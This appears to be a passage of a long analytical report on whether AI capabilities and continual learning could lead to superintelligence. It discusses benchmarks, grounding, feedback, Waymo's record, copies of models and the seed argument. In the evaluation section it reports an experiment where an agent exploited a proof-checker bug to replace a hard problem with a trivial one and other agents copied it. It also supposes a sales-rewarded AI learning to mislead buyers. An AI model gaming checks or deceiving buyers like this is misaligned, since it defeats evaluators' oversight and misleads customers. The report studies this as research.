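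Genewein and colleagues agree with Sutton that continual learning is missing, but mostly disagree about how to add it. They think AGI needs continual learning in addition to pretraining, fine-tuning, extra computation at the time of answering and tool use. They think it also needs a nearly unlimited context, which might come from networks that carry a compact running state forward or from storing and retrieving a model's internal activity. In their view, today's paradigm may grow into AGI fairly smoothly, mostly by adding components rather than replacing them. But they do not rule out Sutton's view, since some faults might come from training on large pre-collected datasets.

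### How many examples it takes

Learning on the job also requires sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, because most jobs don't supply many. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens, roughly 10,000 times as much. The comparison is unfair, because people also learn from sight and touch, evolution gave their brains a head start, and the model ends up knowing far more facts than any 20-year-old. Still, no company has 10,000 careers' worth of examples from which a model could learn how its clients like their reports.

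Models struggle most with learning that has to last. They do much better within the context window, where a handful of examples may be enough.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that the gap between how models and people learn is one of degree. He argued that people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models are worse at judging their own work and get less from each adjustment, but they are improving at both. He also estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, or about 3,000 lifetimes. If a training method learned as much from each example as the best people do, with the same computation, a run of that size would almost immediately produce something vastly superhuman. So either AI will go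 on needing more examples than people do, or it will have to spend much more computation on each one.

An AI with poor sample efficiency might still make a lot of progress by using more data and compute. Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AI learns on the job as well as the best people do.

### What the 2026 experiments found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a test designed to separate learning from prior ability. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent scores higher when it needs fewer queries, so its score should rise as it works out these conventions. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

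Each agent does the whole series twice, once with its memory and once starting fresh on every question. If *r* is the average reward, then

gain = (*r*(with memory) − *r*(fresh)) / (*r*(maximum) − *r*(fresh)).

An agent that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The table gives average gains for the two models that the researchers tested with the most kinds of memory.

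| How the agent remembers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Writes its own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | not tested | 8.6% |

The best result came from keeping a plain transcript. The margins of error are several points wide, so the top few entries are close to a tie, but the elaborate memory systems clearly didn't beat the transcript. Agents held on to early wrong beliefs even after feedback had contradicted them, and some drew false general rules from a few cases. Even the top system learned almost nothing in three of the six domains: poker, studies of patient groups, and adapting to a codebase. The codebase result is surprising because written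 memory ought to work best in software.

Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that updates its weights, and their sequences contained tens of problems, about as many as a person might meet in a few weeks. The models they tested are also several releases old. The results are good evidence that memory was a weakness in the first half of 2026, but weaker evidence that it still is.

The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, used newer models and more realistic work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five levels, which are successive assignments in the same job. In one task, about maintaining an old processor design, the agent finds out which bug fixes affect the company's chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks security and writes a notice for customers, using its earlier findings throughout. It must satisfy every item on a checklist to reach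 the next level. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each level. Across 17 systems, the feedback and second try added a median of 5.3 percentage points.

The paper concludes that sustained learning is hard for current models, but its totals don't quite show that. An agent with a fixed 75% chance of passing each level it reached would complete all five about 24% of the time and pass about 46% of levels overall, counting the levels it never reached as failures. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones, so the results could reflect errors compounding, as they do on any long job. The levels also get harder, so a steady pass rate might even mean that the agent was learning enough to keep up. Only a comparison with the same agent without its memory, as in Asawa and colleagues'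 test, can distinguish between these explanations.

The most relevant test for the seed reading is on AI research itself. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives an agent a sequence of machine-learning projects. In each one, the agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and submits its best solution within a fixed budget. The test measures whether experience from earlier projects changes where the agent starts, what it explores and how good its final solution is.

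### What could stand in for learning

Aschenbrenner hoped that very long inputs would let a model absorb a job's background, and Asawa and colleagues' results partly support him, since the full transcript did so well. Transcripts keep the details that summaries drop, but they are expensive, and a year of work won't fit in a model's input. Written notes should also work better in some jobs than others, because some skills, such as an editor's sense of timing, are harder to write down. Patel concedes that software engineering is very text-based, and so is much of AI research, where programs log every experiment.

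Frequent retraining is the other main substitute. An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to the essay in the Dwarkesh Podcast, described a gradual route in which developers fine-tune the model weekly, and later daily, on data that increasingly comes from its work. He called this solution "janky" and expected better ones to replace it within months, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. He thought disagreement on this point mostly explained the gap between Patel's forecast of 2032 and his own of 2028.

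Start-ups are already selling early versions of this kind of learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram trains a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Reinforcement learning usually scores each attempt against others at the same task, but a law firm doesn't do the same piece of work 16 times. Trajectory's method learns from a single real attempt, which another system grades. Sequoia Capital reports that the method raised an open model's score from 4% to 18% on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. The relative gain is large, but the result comes from people with a product to sell, and the model still fails most of the tasks.

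A developer can run a million copies of a model in different jobs and then retrain one model on what all of them learned, an advantage no human worker has. For this reason, Patel thought that an AI able to learn on the job might "functionally become a superintelligence" quite quickly, without any further algorithmic progress. Greenblatt cautioned that this would take longer if such learning needs a lot of computation. Genewein and colleagues also warn that records of another agent's actions can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions, since they may leave out what that agent knew when it acted.

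Finally, one generation of models can teach the next by leaving behind work such as proofs, programs, experimental results and worked solutions. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which made people far more capable in recent history without much change in their genes. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, shows how these improvements can compound. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would have chosen unaided, then trained the network to pick those moves directly, so the next search started from a stronger network. A language model can likewise spend hours on a problem and leave a solution that its successor learns to produce in minutes.

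This works as long as something separates good solutions from bad ones, because models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stagnate or get worse. It is also slow for customers. The shop would not know whether the agent had learned about telephone orders until the next model was released.

### Whether this is a fifth capability

The broadest definition of "reasoning solved" covers learning any new task, so it includes continual learning. But nobody measures reasoning that way, and by the usual measures a model can improve at reasoning without improving at continual learning. GPT-5 reasoned much better than GPT-4 but still scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. In Asawa and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5% from its full history, less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 did, so a more powerful model isn't necessarily a better learner.

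On the direct reading, superintelligence therefore requires a fifth capability, continual learning. An AI can't be far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks if an ordinary employee overtakes it after six months on the job. Continual learning is also necessary on the scale reading, though pooling experience across copies could make up for each copy learning slowly.

On the seed reading, multimodality, reasoning, tool use and coding might be enough to produce continual learning. An agent that can code can write its own memory software, or collect examples of its mistakes and start a training run on them. Both steps require better judgement about what is worth keeping than current agents have, but not a new kind of ability. Automated researchers would also work on continual learning directly, using logs of past experiments in place of memories. Research taste would be the hardest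 thing for them to replace. Human researchers develop it over years, partly from failed experiments they never wrote up.

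## Practice, feedback and physical action in the real world

Even an AI that can learn on the job needs practice and feedback. The argument's fourth step is that AI gets enough of both from the world to become good at work that no automatic test can grade. Critics often reply that AI lacks grounding, a connection between a system's internal states and the world, but they use the word for three different complaints. The first is about meaning, since a model that learned the word "apple" from text may not know what an apple is. The second is about feedback, since it is hard to get good at work without seeing the results. A system could know what apples are and still not know which ones will sell. The third is about physical action, since curing a disease or building a chip factory takes hands, equipment and time.

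### Whether words connect to things

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel argues that a language model can sound as if it understands the world without doing so. A program that has never seen a kitchen could reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because it knows that fridges are bigger than apples. Or it could use a special rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, a model could learn a vast number of such rules and sound as if it understood kitchens. Spiegel thinks language models mostly do something like this.

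Some of the evidence comes from a model trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position on the board from the model's internal state, which suggested that it had a picture of the game. But a later analysis found that the model also used shortcuts that sometimes fail, such as treating a square as empty if it hadn't appeared before a certain other square in the list. Spiegel adds that Othello is an easy case because people can play it with pen and paper, whereas a task like sweeping a floor requires physical action.

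Spiegel doesn't expect adding sight and sound to solve the problem. Multimodal models turn words and pictures into the same kind of vectors, but each type of output has its own separately trained decoder, so a concept's meaning can differ from one output type to another. He would prefer one perception system for text and images, and one action system for writing and moving.

A program with special rules and a program that understands kitchens give the same answers about familiar things, so telling them apart means testing them on unfamiliar ones. The results so far are mixed. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of games it had never seen, which would be hard to do with a stock of shortcuts about other games. But those games are symbolic, like Othello. On videos of physical events, the best models of October 2025 performed close to chance.

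Yuan and Chua (2026), in *Situation Perception*, argue that superintelligence needs the ability to build an internal simulation of a situation, act on it and revise it when the world disagrees. They distinguish two predictions that a system might make about the next state of the world, *z*(*t* + 1):

P(*z*(*t* + 1) | *z*(*t*)) and P(*z*(*t* + 1) | *z*(*t*), do(*a*)).

A system's prediction of what it will observe given the current state can differ from its prediction of what it will observe if it takes action *a*. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down doesn't make a storm more likely. A system that has only watched barometers could easily confuse the two predictions, whereas one that can push the needle can test whether doing so affects the weather.

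They propose three tests: predicting where a dropped apple goes, learning an unfamiliar game without a manual, and working out what someone with a false belief will do. They report no results. However, the game test closely resembles ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it has at least one part of the supposedly missing ability, if only in simple worlds.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree that symbols need grounding, a connection to something outside themselves, but deny that this requires a body. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that language models show prediction is possible without grounding, but that the other three require it because a system has to tell good outcomes from bad ones and see what its actions change. A digital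 environment with consistent rules can provide this grounding. Their example is an agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online in a fixed time. It can write and sell small programs, compare how much each kind of work earns, and ask a cooperative person to transfer money or prove that a human is present.

Ma and Narayanan's definition of intelligence makes their conclusion easier to reach, because it leaves out physical intuition, which they say may well require a body. Even so, they answer the objection about meaning fairly well for agents that use tools. When the agent in the online shop deletes a line of code about discounts, a test fails, and when it repairs the line, the total on the bill changes. The word "discount" is then connected to something the agent can affect. Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich enough digital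 world is hard to build. Agents without bodies have since made enough progress that they seem to have conceded too much.

### World models and new concepts

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2022 that machines need world models and that predicting text is a poor way to get them. He also thinks predicting video pixel by pixel is a mistake, because most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable and unimportant. He proposes training a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next. The system can then plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the action whose result is closest to its goal.

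Meta, where LeCun then worked, tried this on robots in June 2025 with its V-JEPA 2 model. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories absent from its training data, it controlled an arm that picked up unfamiliar objects and placed them correctly in 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but at 80% per object, an arm would clear a table of ten objects without a mistake only about 11% of the time. The result is well over a year old.

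World models may complement current systems rather than compete with them. Genewein and colleagues list world models among the ways today's approach could evolve, and leave open whether developers will have to design them or whether they will emerge from training.

The same paper describes a deeper version of the worry about meaning, which it calls the "abstraction barrier". Models inherit concepts such as force and causality from people, who drew them from the physical world over millennia. The paper argues that a modern model trained on an equally large amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. It might recombine old concepts very quickly without forming any new ones.

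This is a good thought experiment, but it withholds measurements as well as theories. Scholars before Newton lacked the measurements that later physicists had, and no amount of conceptual talent would have let them deduce the speed of light. A fairer test would give the model the measurements and withhold only the theories. Even if the barrier is real, it may only limit individual systems. Genewein and colleagues think a large enough group of systems could still get far beyond human level.

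### Reed's argument from practice

The objection about feedback applies even to a system that understands every word. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the best-developed version of it. Reed accepts that AI research may soon be automated, but denies that a data centre full of automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would quickly become superintelligent at everything else.

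Reed starts from the premise that people need practice to get good at most things. AI models seem to be good at what developers have let them practise, which would explain why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Reed cites the start-up Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building an environment that corrects one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to buy so many environments if training on one task widely improved performance on others.

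Reed's next premise is that for most work the companies have nothing for their models to practise on. The internet contains a lot of writing about running a restaurant or negotiating with a militia, but it is description and advice, not a record of somebody doing it. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He claims that, for AI, most other occupations are now in the position programming would be in if the internet had never existed.

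On this view, better sample efficiency would not help, because even a system that learns ten thousand times as much from each example learns nothing when it has no examples.

Simulation would not help either, for two reasons. First, automated researchers could not tell whether a simulated skill matched the real one. Automatic grading works best in programming, yet Reed mentions that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The second reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. What customers want becomes known only when millions of them choose, so even a perfect simulator couldn't contain that information before a product is on sale.

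Reed concludes that the missing practice must come from deploying AI throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive. An isolated system would improve on its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### How well the argument holds up

The premise about practice is true of excellence but less true of competence. Many founders manage to raise their first large investment by using what they know about negotiation, their company and people in general. So having no examples of a task rarely means having no relevant experience, and the question becomes how much transfers from related tasks. In the training experiments described earlier, skills transferred best among subjects with exact answers, which gives Reed some support. First-time founders are also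 seldom the best negotiators involved in a deal, and a superintelligence has to be far better than the best, so the argument is stronger against superintelligence than against AGI.

Simulators can do more than Reed allows. Genewein and colleagues point out that wherever a good simulator exists, more computing power allows more practice. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent this way, on a huge number of automatically generated tasks in simulated worlds. Researchers are also building simulated societies out of language models. Checking whether simulated customers behave like real ones would still require real customers, so Reed is right that simulation can't replace the world entirely. But checking a simulator can take much less data than learning everything from the real world. Aircraft designers, for example, test many shapes on a computer and build only a few.

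Reed treats Hayek's point about information as if it were about skill. No negotiator knows beforehand what the other side will accept, but a good one finds out by asking questions and watching reactions. Reed describes planning for weeks for a twelve-hour game of *Twilight Imperium*, a board game, and seeing his plans collapse within minutes of starting. A better player would not have known the opponents' intentions either, but would have adapted to them. A superintelligence could likewise be deployed without knowing what people want and learn it quickly.

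Reed anticipates this reply, which amounts to continual learning, and asks how automated researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without real problems to try it on. They could use any problems that are new to the learner, such as the ARC-AGI games or the database with hidden conventions in Asawa and colleagues' test. A method that learned quickly in thousands of unrelated settings would probably also learn quickly in a restaurant, though a restaurant differs from a game in ways that nobody may have thought to include in the tests.

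AI companies already have enormous numbers of customers, so the isolated data centre isn't a very realistic picture, either. Genewein and colleagues expect regular use by millions or billions of people to provide valuable training data. Reed himself suggests that the companies could enter one industry after another, or pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. The companies would then be limited by how soon results come back and whether customers agree to share them. Results may come back within hours for an advertisement but take years for a decision to enter a new market.

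Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that automated AI research would produce superintelligence in every field within weeks, but a weaker reason to expect decades of delay. It hardly affects the first step of the seed reading, because AI companies have plenty of their own research for AI systems to practise on.

### Measuring ability beyond the human level

Reed is concerned with ordinary work, where customers can at least say whether they are satisfied. Genewein and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the "evaluation problem". To keep improving a system, developers need a signal of which version is better. Nobody knows how to build the signal they need, which has to cover general ability, grow as fast as the system improves, and still work when no person can do the task or judge the answer.

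A simple model shows why a poor signal becomes more harmful as developers rely on it more. Let a test score be

*S* = *Q* + *E*,

where *Q* is a version's true quality and *E* is the test's error. If both are normally distributed around zero and independent, then the expected quality of a version that scores *s* is

*s* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)).

When errors vary as much as quality does, only half of a version's lead on the test reflects higher quality. The test is still useful, because the version with the highest score is still the best choice. It is less reliable if a few versions have found a way to cheat that greatly raises their score *S* without raising their quality *Q*. A developer who compares ten versions may never encounter one of these, but will probably pick one when comparing a million.

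Cheating of this kind already happens. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents, without any instruction to do so, pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers thought that these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in a person.

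Genewein and colleagues see two ways to build a better signal. AI could create new tests automatically, for example by having one system set problems for another, or having two compete. It is hard to ensure that doing well on these tests requires general intelligence. Alternatively, developers could reward progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery, which would be hard to achieve without general intelligence. But discoveries are rare, so that signal would be slow and noisy.

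Reed's preferred signal is success in the market, which has the advantage that customers can judge a product without being cleverer than its supplier. Patients, for example, can tell that they have recovered without understanding the drug. But Goodhart's law applies to markets too. If developers reward a system for sales, it could learn to mislead buyers, and a very capable system might do so for a long time before anyone noticed.

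### Work that has to wait for the world

The last objection is that physical processes take time, and better measurement would not remove it. Genewein and colleagues call this the "embodied bottleneck". An AI may propose a new physical law or biological mechanism in seconds, but somebody has to test it, and chemical reactions and machinery can only go so fast. Simulation only partly avoids the delay, since nobody can simulate complex weather or a new organism precisely for long.

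Suppose that a skill takes 20 rounds of trying something, seeing the result and improving. The process takes 20 minutes if each result takes a minute, but 40 years if each takes two years, as a medical trial might. A million copies of an AI could try a million variations in each round, and might therefore need fewer rounds, but they couldn't make a round any shorter. Speed and copies, the two advantages the scale reading relies on, therefore help much less in medicine than in mathematics. Better reasoning could help more, if it meant choosing experiments so well that three rounds were enough.

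### What long practice has done for driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best available example of a machine with long practice at a physical job. Waymo reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 22,000 years to cover that distance. Waymo compares its crash record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

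| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

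The top row includes a correction for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which Waymo assumes are 32% of all injury crashes. Without it, the reduction would be about 74%. A separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counts 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two studies count different kinds of crash, but both leave little doubt that the cars are safer than people on the city streets where the cars mostly drive.

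Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The company tested on them for years before offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It paused the rides in May 2026 because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction, and was starting them again by late July, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Then three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, and another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according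 to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided at the construction site, so a crash rate would not have revealed the problem. This is a mild form of Reed's worry that a system can be excellent by the main measure and still do something any passenger would recognise as wrong. The incidents also illustrate a weakness of copies, because three cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same site. Three human drivers would have been less likely to do so.

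On the whole, Waymo's record supports the premise that practice produces skill. It also suggests that practice is a slow way to learn about rare events. A situation that arises once in a hundred million miles would have come up about three times in Waymo's history. Knowing about the problem was not enough to fix it, either. In November, after Waymo had taken corrective action, its cars failed in the same way they had in the spring.

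But the case can also be used to argue against Reed. Most people know without practice that they shouldn't drive into a construction site, because they know what cones and workers mean. If Waymo's cars lack this general knowledge, a broader model might avoid the mistake without any additional driving experience. Waymo's system was built for driving, so its record is better evidence about practice than about how well a general model could drive.

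### Whether superintelligence needs a body

Superintelligence, as defined at the start of this report, is about cognitive tasks, so a system could qualify without being able to do physical tasks such as untying a knot. The AI Futures Project's threshold covers only jobs that people can do remotely. Genewein and colleagues refer to virtually all domains of human activity, which sounds broader, but they exclude progress in robotics from their discussion. Spiegel disagrees with leaving out physical tasks. He thinks a definition of AGI must include repairing a car and preparing food, because otherwise the word "general" is misleading.

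The narrower definition seems reasonable, because we don't consider a physicist less intelligent for being paralysed. But cognitive tasks such as planning an operation, designing a bridge and working out why an engine stalls depend on knowing how physical things behave. A system that had read everything about engines might still be worse at diagnosing them than a mechanic who had taken hundreds apart. The direct reading therefore requires a lot of physical knowledge, even if it requires no physical skill.

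People could do the physical work for an AI system. In Ma and Narayanan's example, the agent has all the ideas and a person carries out its instructions. A superintelligent biologist could work with a laboratory's staff in the same way, but it would then depend on how fast the staff worked and how accurately they reported what they saw. However intelligent the system was, the speed of laboratories and factories would largely determine how soon it could deliver many of the things people expect from superintelligence, such as new medicines.

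The seed reading depends least on the physical world. Automated researchers can run most of their experiments on computers, where the main constraint is computing power. They would depend on the physical world again when they needed better chips, which somebody has to design, manufacture and install.

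## How capable agents could lead to superintelligence

Suppose that the four capabilities, plus whatever memory and practice they turn out to need, produce agents about as able as a person. The fifth step of the argument is that these agents lead to superintelligence. This could happen if very many fast copies of them work together, or if they build better AI than people can.

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways to get from AGI to ASI. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data. They could discover a new paradigm. Many AGIs could form a collective that is superintelligent even though none of its members is. Or AI could improve AI (recursive self-improvement). Progress will probably come from several of these at once, and each can help the others. For example, automated researchers might find the new paradigm, and more computing power would let a company run a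 larger collective. Only scaling has a record long enough to extrapolate from. Recursive self-improvement has no precedent, and Genewein and colleagues think it could accelerate explosively, taper off quickly or do anything in between.

### Millions of copies

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has trained a human-level agent can run many copies on the same computers. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second.

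The number of copies of a model that its training computers can run rises as models grow. Developers get the most from extra computation for training by increasing the model's size and its training data by the same factor. With a hundred times the computation, they would train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy would need ten times as much computation to run, so the computers that trained it could run ten times as many copies as before.

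*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from OpenAI's computing capacity instead. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. By these figures, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The paper allows for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction.

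The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models, but the first one might cost far more. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

However, running costs are falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, investment in chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about eleven a year, which they round down to ten. If that rate lasted a decade, people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today, more than one for each person on Earth. Growth in investment is the factor least likely to last that long.

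### What numbers can and can't do

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees. Copying a human-level agent and running it on fast computers provides speed and numbers fairly directly, but not the greater cleverness of a quality superintelligence.

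Speed and numbers may be enough for human-level systems to meet the DeepMind standard for ASI. Genewein and colleagues set that standard at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, and they find it hard not to call millions of much faster human-level systems ASI. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in that time. A million copies of a human-level system, working at human speed, would do as much in under four months, so the amount of labour is no obstacle.

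The quality of the labour might limit what many copies of an AGI could achieve. Genewein and colleagues define an AGI as matching the median person, and a million average adults probably couldn't do the work of a physics department however long they had. Their case for reaching superintelligence through many copies is much more convincing if each copy matches a leading expert.

A 1999 chess game gives some idea of what a large group can achieve together. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won, but only after a long and difficult game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the group played far better than its average member, though still not as well as one exceptional player.

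Copies of an AI could cooperate better than a crowd of voters. They can start with identical memories and exchange information much faster than people can talk. Large human organisations need layers of managers because no chief executive can speak to everyone, but Genewein and colleagues imagine an AGI chief executive who could talk to every employee. Adding more copies would also be quick. The chip industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to maintain its rate of progress, and training those people took decades. A company with automated researchers could have 20 times as many within hours by moving computers from other work.

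Human groups also gain from specialisation. As Genewein and colleagues point out, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialists are often the same model given different instructions. Nobody yet knows how much near-identical copies can gain from specialising.

### Work that does not divide

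Some problems can't be shared out at all. If workers can divide a fraction *f* of a job among *n* of them, but have to do the rest in order, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

In computer science, Amdahl's law describes how the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra workers can speed it up. If nine tenths of a job can be divided, a million workers finish it only about ten times as fast as one worker, because the remaining tenth takes as long as ever. Much research has this structure, since what to try next depends on what the last attempt found. Chan and colleagues argue that even unlimited labour could not produce unlimited progress, and one reason they give is that some problems must be solved in sequence.

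Faster thinking can speed up work that can't be divided among copies. If each copy also thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, the job in the example gets done about a thousand times faster, provided the part that can't be divided consists of thinking. If that part consists of waiting for a medical trial, thinking faster doesn't shorten it.

Other problems can be split among workers, but they grow too fast for extra workers to help much. In a typical chess position a player has around 30 possible moves, so looking one move further ahead means checking about 30 times as many sequences. With a million times as much computing power, a program that checked every sequence would see only about four moves further. Genewein and colleagues note that brute force fails on nearly every realistic problem, and that progress has come from searching more cleverly. Chan and colleagues suggest that even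 an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

The quantity route therefore leads most easily to an AI that is superhuman at work with many separable parts, such as testing a million candidate molecules in simulation or checking a large body of software for faults. It leads less easily to superhuman ability at problems that depend on one deep idea. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. A huge, fast collective wouldn't have to find every deep idea itself if it could take the research route and design a better mind to find them.

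### The seed argument

I. J. Good's argument began with a machine that already surpassed people at everything. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence describes a more gradual version, in which researchers delegate whatever they can to current models, use that help to build the next models sooner, and can then delegate more of the work to those. The post dates from around the time of GPT-4, when this had barely begun, though it mentions one researcher who put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

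In its modern form, the argument has five premises.

1. Coding agents take over the programming at AI companies before AI automates most other kinds of work.
2. This speeds up AI research, because researchers can test more ideas.
3. Faster research produces AI with research taste as good as the best human researchers', after which no part of the research needs a person.
4. The automated researchers build the abilities that still lag, such as continual learning, reliable vision and judgement about work that no test can grade.
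5. Progress then lasts long enough, and is fast enough, to carry AI far past the best people in virtually every field.

The case for the first premise is strong. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that automating it would give a company a major advantage over its competitors. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have more data on it.

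Amdahl's law limits the second premise. If programming takes half of a project's time, making it instant can at most double the project's speed. Automating 95% of the work could make the project 20 times as fast, and automating 99% could make it 100 times as fast. Eth and Davidson reason that with 95% of tasks automated, people could give the remaining tasks 20 times as much attention as before. The biggest gains therefore come near the end of automation, and a few tasks that are hard to automate can hold back most of the benefit.

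Research taste is the most uncertain part. Training on checkable problems seems to help least with open-ended judgement, but AI research does provide feedback, because researchers can measure whether an experiment improves a model. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. This gives the seed argument some support, though choosing among existing ideas is easier than coming up with a good one.

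### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has built much of this argument into a three-stage simulation. The same formulas apply throughout, but different factors limit progress over time.

Stage 1 ends with the Automated Coder. The group extends METR's trend in time horizons and guesses how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coding staff. It then adjusts the trend for shortages of chips, workers or energy, which could flatten it, and for AI's own help with research, which could steepen it. The group also expects doublings of the horizon to get easier eventually, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

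Stage 2 begins with the Automated Coder and ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves. If AI has learned to choose experiments well by the time it can do all the coding, the stage could be very short.

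In Stage 3, AI does all the research. One milestone is a Superintelligent AI Researcher, which is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. The other two, Top-Expert-Dominating AI and ASI, require similar progress across virtually all cognitive work.

By Stage 3, faster coding adds little, because the automated researchers are mostly waiting for computers to run their experiments. But they can still choose better experiments. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and two of them lead to improvements. If its researchers get better at choosing and four lead to improvements, progress doubles without more computers. If this skill, called taste, improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity", and its fastest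 simulated runs usually involve one.

Only some of the model's numbers come from data, and the group describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what the seed argument depends on than for supporting it. The argument depends most on taste, which is also the ability researchers least know how to measure.

### When a feedback loop speeds up

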